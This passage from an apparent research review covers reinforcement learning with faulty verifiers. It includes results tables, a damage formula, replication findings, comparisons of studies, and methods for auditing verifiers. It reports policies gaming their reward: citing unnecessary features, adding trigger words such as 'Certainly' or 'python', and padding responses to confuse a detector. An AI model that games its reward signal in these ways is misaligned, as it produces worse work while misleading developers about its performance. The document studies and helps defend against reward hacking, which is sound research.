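| Exact | 0 | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Decision-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 137 | 0.714 |
| Noisy, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0 | 0.821 |
| Noisy, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noisy, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0 | 0.641 |
| Coarse | 0.036 | +0.020 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
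| Outdated | 0.066 | −0.083 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 26 | 0.865 |

In the first run with the sufficiency verifier, the proxy reward reached 0.940 on the held-out requests while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to cite features that didn't matter. The average number of features cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5, whereas with the exact verifier it fell from 5.3 to 3.9. One late explanation cited eight features, of which only three mattered, and its proxy reward was 1.00 while its true reward was 0.55. The explanations also got slightly shorter, so a monitor for longer responses would have missed the change. The recall-only verifier led to the same behaviour.

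The decision-only verifier provided no training signal in 137 of the 150 steps because all eight explanations received the same score. The prompt already contained the decision, so the policy only had to repeat it. The result is therefore less likely to hold in ordinary mathematics training, where the policy has to find the answer itself and its responses to one question often differ in correctness.

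The noisy verifier did more harm than its error rates suggest. With a 15% error rate per feature, the chance that the program gets at least one of ten features wrong is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80%, so most explanations received a reward based on the wrong features. The final true reward was about as low as with the sufficiency verifier. But a developer would have noticed a problem, since the noisy verifier's own scores ended between 0.35 and 0.52, while the sufficiency verifier's were close to perfect.

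The judge ended at 0.865, almost the same as the exact verifier's average of 0.871. The researchers had expected the policy to exploit the judge, because at the start of training it gave the policy's explanations an average of 0.884 when their true reward was 0.731. On the audit's prepared explanations, however, the same judge's scores were slightly too low. The sign of the gap can therefore change with the set of responses, so it is less stable than the paper's classification implies. The result also comes from a single run, and the judge only had to list the features an explanation mentioned, which is much easier than deciding whether an argument is sound.

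### A formula for the damage

The paper defines damage as the exact verifier's average final true reward, 0.871, minus the final true reward with the faulty verifier. It fits the results with

damage ≈ β × s × u

where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps in which the scores differed and the policy could learn. The coefficient β is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones.

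For the first sufficiency run, s is 0.209 and u is (150 − 68)/150, or 0.547. The formula gives

1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 ≈ 0.207

and the observed damage was 0.871 − 0.667 = 0.204. Few of the other runs fit as closely. For the decision-only verifier, the formula gives 0.071, less than half of the observed 0.158.

This failure follows from the definition of damage. Training with the exact verifier raised the true reward by 0.140, so a policy that learned nothing would have a damage of 0.140. But if a verifier never provides a signal, u is zero and the formula predicts no damage. Even in the sufficiency run, about two thirds of the damage was improvement that the policy missed, and only 0.064 was a decline in the true reward.

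The researchers also fitted the formula after these training runs had finished, so it was not a prediction. They took s from an audit they ran afterwards and u from the complete runs. To predict the damage, a developer would have to estimate u from a short trial run. That estimate could be too high if more groups tie later in training, as scores approach the maximum.

#### Are optimistic errors worse?

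The higher β suggests that, after adjusting for the number of useful steps, optimistic verifiers do 2.3 times as much damage for the same ranking errors. Without that adjustment, two verifiers with similar selection errors did similar damage in these runs. The sufficiency verifier, which is optimistic, had a selection error of 0.209 and did damage of 0.204 and 0.232. The 15% noisy verifier had a selection error of 0.192 and did damage of 0.193 and 0.223. The sufficiency verifier has the higher β because it did its damage in about 60% as many useful steps.

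If we fit the paper's data using selection error alone, the coefficient is 0.60 for optimistic verifiers and 0.76 for pessimistic ones. Without the decision-only run, the optimistic coefficient rises to 1.01. Either way, most of the apparent asymmetry disappears. A better reason to fear optimistic errors is that the policy can learn to trigger them while the proxy reward keeps rising.

### What replicated

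The researchers repeated the experiment with different training software and hardware, using Qwen3-4B and another small model, Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten runs, and the damage was more than two standard errors above zero in seven. The policy again learned to cite unnecessary features.

These runs better support the claim that optimistic errors do more harm. With matching settings and two seeds, the sufficiency verifier did damage of 0.083 and 0.093, while the 15% noisy verifier did 0.018 and 0.012. The 30% noisy verifier did slightly less damage than the sufficiency verifier, despite a much higher selection error. The fitted coefficients were 0.565 for optimistic verifiers and 0.175 for pessimistic ones, a ratio of 3.2, although its 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5.

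The size of the damage did not replicate. The sufficiency verifier's damage averaged 0.218 in the original experiment but ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the new runs. In the first new run, the original formula predicted damage of 0.311, but the observed damage was 0.084. For the decision-only verifier, it predicted 0.389, but the observed damage was 0.033. The researchers tested the number of trained parameters, the compression of the model and the numerical precision as explanations, but none accounted for the difference. A developer can therefore use selection error to compare verifiers, but not to calculate how much performance a run will lose.

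The policy's ability may matter too. Damage was 0.017 with the original Phi model and 0.087 after longer fine-tuning had made the model better at the task. A more capable policy might be better at finding the exploit, but the difference in damage is only about 1.4 standard errors and could be chance.

The researchers also adapted 14 published access-control policies from real software. The audit gave selection errors similar to the earlier ones, at 0.488 for the decision-only verifier and 0.165 for the sufficiency verifier. Training on these policies revealed little because the task was too easy, and even the exact verifier gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps.

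The real rules also exposed a weakness in using F1 as the true reward. A policy trained on the sufficiency verifier still cited nearly every feature when tested on five of the real rule sets. Citing almost everything gave it very high recall, so its average F1 was 0.779, nominally the highest of the six models in the test. The reward is calculated exactly, but the choice of F1 is a judgement, and in this test the high score hid the policy's unnecessary citations.

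### Why studies of noisy verifiers disagree

Researchers disagree about how accurate a verifier needs to be. The case for tolerance begins with a simple calculation. Suppose a yes-or-no verifier accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong responses and rejects a share ρ⁻ of correct ones. If the errors depend only on whether a response is correct, a correct response earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference between them is

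J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

which Gupta and Joshi give as the factor by which errors shrink the training signal. If both rates are 20%, J is 0.6. The signal is weaker, but it still favours correct responses, so longer training might make up for the errors.

For a yes-or-no verifier, the selection error over all pairs of one correct and one wrong response is (ρ⁺ + ρ⁻)/2, which equals (1 − J)/2. Selection error therefore gives no information beyond the two error rates in this case, but it also applies to rewards with many possible values.

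#### Random errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on short Python tasks. Their main experiment reversed all the scores in a group with a fixed probability, using a new random draw each time. The average test score stayed within one percentage point of the noise-free score of 0.890 at noise rates up to 20%, and was two points lower at 30%. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the experiment doesn't establish a safe level of noise.

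Reversing all the scores in a group is an unusually mild type of noise. If the correct advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1, the reversal gives −1, +1, +1 and −1. When this happens 20% of the time, the average advantages are +0.6, −0.6, −0.6 and +0.6, which keep the correct signs. Reversing the scores of individual responses is more disruptive because it scrambles the comparison within a group. At a rate of 10%, it lowered the best score to 0.864, compared with 0.891 for reversing whole groups, though with only two runs.

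Plesner and colleagues also used language models as verifiers. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's test score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward rose. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.871. They acknowledge that their random noise doesn't represent this kind of persistent error.

#### Errors that a policy can learn

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied persistent errors. They trained policies to add and subtract decimal numbers and made the verifier wrongly accept or reject responses with particular features.

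Wrong rejections mostly delayed learning. In the most extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while another model, OLMo, learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. Rejecting every response to one type of question would be worse, because the model would have no way around the error.

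Accepting wrong responses did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the policy added the word to mostly sound reasoning and stopped improving early. When the accepted word was "python", the policy wrote imitation code with made-up output, and its accuracy collapsed. To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a feature as the average true advantage of the responses that contain it. For example, if the true advantages in a group of four responses are +1, −1, −1 and +1, and the feature appears only in the two wrong responses, its conditional advantage is −1.

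Rewarding a common feature with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse. If the advantage was positive, performance usually levelled off instead. Rare features with a negative advantage tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them.

The overall error rate did not predict these outcomes. One verifier accepted wrong numbers within a certain distance above or below the correct answer. Another accepted them on one side only. The second verifier made strictly fewer errors but led to worse results, especially for OLMo. The likely reason is that it trained the policy to guess consistently too high or too low.

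Selection error, which *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* presents as an answer to this problem, can't explain this example. Both verifiers accept every correct answer, and the one-sided verifier accepts only a subset of the wrong answers that the two-sided verifier accepts. Its selection error therefore can't be higher than the two-sided verifier's on any set of test responses. The sign of the error doesn't distinguish them either, because both are optimistic. Selection error worked better in the access-control experiment partly because the test set already included explanations that cited every feature, which was the exploit the policy later learned.

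#### Which error is worse?

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, report that rejecting correct answers does more harm than accepting wrong ones. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K and flipped individual rewards at random, with separate rates for the two errors.

Their fitted equations don't support that conclusion well. With 30% false positives and no false negatives, the equation for the 1.5-billion-parameter model predicts a final accuracy 8.5 points higher than with a perfect verifier. With the rates swapped, it predicts a gain of 7.8 points. The two errors have almost the same predicted effect, and gains this large from random mistakes suggest the equation fits poorly in this range. For the 0.5-billion-parameter model, false positives look worse, with a predicted loss of 6.1 points against 2.1 for false negatives.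 Mitsuhashi and colleagues ran each setting only once.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, show that the damage from a verifier's errors depends on how training uses the verifier. In one experiment, a model trained on a fixed number of its own programs, selected by the verifier. Replacing a quarter of these with wrong programs lowered the model's score on new problems by 1.58 points. Discarding three quarters of the correct programs had almost no effect, because enough correct ones remained.

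With GRPO, rejecting correct programs seemed to do more harm than accepting wrong ones. The verifier rejected a quarter of correct programs in one set of runs and accepted a quarter of wrong ones in another. Scored by an accurate verifier, the programs the policy wrote during training averaged 0.608 with the wrong rejections and 0.696 without verifier errors. On new problems, the wrong rejections did 1.90 points more harm than the wrong acceptances, but the interval for this difference includes zero.

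GRPO penalises a correct response that the verifier rejects, whereas selection leaves it out. A group of four correct responses should produce no training signal. If the verifier rejects one of them, that response gets an advantage of −1.73 and the policy learns to avoid it. If all four are wrong and the verifier accepts one, that response gets an advantage of +1.73 and the policy learns to favour it. Wrong rejections should therefore matter more when the policy is usually right, and wrong acceptances when it is usually wrong.

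#### How far the type of error explains the results

| Study | Error | Can the policy learn to trigger or avoid it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Random reversal of whole groups | No | Small loss up to 30% |
| Mitsuhashi and colleagues | Random flips of individual rewards | No | Largest loss when both error rates are high |
| Egashira and colleagues | Rejects a format or language | Yes, by avoiding it | Delay |
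| Egashira and colleagues | Accepts "Certainly" | Yes, with sound reasoning | Early plateau |
| Egashira and colleagues | Accepts "python" | Yes, with bad reasoning | Collapse |
| *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* | Accepts unnecessary features | Yes | Proxy rises while true reward falls |

The type of error explains most of the disagreement. Studies that found noise tolerable mostly used random errors, which a policy can't learn to trigger, while those that found lasting damage used errors tied to something the policy could do on every question. The weak Python tests that Zhang studied fall in between, because their errors were persistent but didn't carry over from one task to the next.

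Random noise did severe damage in the original access-control experiment but little in the replication, even at the same noise rates, and this difference remains unexplained. None of these studies shows whether false positives or false negatives are worse in GRPO when both are random.

### Auditing without an exact answer

Most tasks that need a judge have no program that can calculate the true reward. *No Free Checker* describes three ways to validate a verifier for these tasks: compare it with human labels, measure the policy trained with it, or search for inputs it scores wrongly. Only the first and third can be done before a trial run.

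Selection error is easier to estimate than the true reward because the developer only needs to know which of two responses is better. They can often create such a pair themselves. For instance, they can take a good medical answer and delete the warning about when to see a doctor, add several irrelevant remedies, or replace a correct dose with a wrong one. They then count how often the verifier scores the worse response at least as highly as the original. Policies trained on rubrics learned to add unnecessary material, so the tests should include padded responses.

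The signed gap is harder to estimate because people would have to grade a sample of responses on the same scale as the verifier, using the same rubric. For a yes-or-no verifier, they only need to label responses as correct or incorrect and compare the share the verifier accepts with the share that is correct.

Human mistakes also distort the estimate. If people order a share e of pairs wrongly, and their errors are independent of the verifier's, the measured selection error is

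s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e

If people were wrong 10% of the time, a verifier with a true selection error of 0.09, like the harmless judge, would appear to have an error of 0.17. This is close to the 0.21 of the sufficiency verifier, which policies exploited. A developer can correct for people's error rate, e, if they know it, and could estimate it by having several experts order some of the pairs. But if people and the verifier make the same mistakes, the audit will make the verifier look better than it is.

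The variety of the pairs matters more than their number, because even thousands of pairs won't reveal an exploit that none of them contains. With 200 independent pairs and a selection error of 0.2, the 95% margin is about ±0.055, which is small enough to distinguish the judge from the sufficiency verifier.

A few known correct answers can be enough to screen out many bad verifiers. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested sets of acceptable answers that a language model had written for programming tasks. Without screening, these sets wrongly rejected correct solutions 71.1% of the time. Keeping only the sets that accepted one known correct solution reduced the rate to 1.3%, but left only 23.8% of the sets. This screening doesn't test whether the remaining sets accept wrong solutions, so it should be used together with the test on deliberately worsened responses.

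A policy can learn behaviour that was absent from the original test set, so a developer should repeat the audit on new responses during training. Moya and colleagues propose using correctness labels, which such an audit can provide, from a sample of the policy's responses to adjust its updates. In simple simulated decision problems, this reduced hacking and increased the share of correct responses.

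Egashira and colleagues took a more direct approach and occasionally replaced the faulty verifier with an exact one. When the faulty verifier made training plateau early, using the exact one every ten steps was mostly enough to reduce the plateau to a delay. The policies usually kept the behaviour that fooled the faulty verifier but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. When the faulty verifier caused a collapse, an exact check every ten steps only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required a check every second step.
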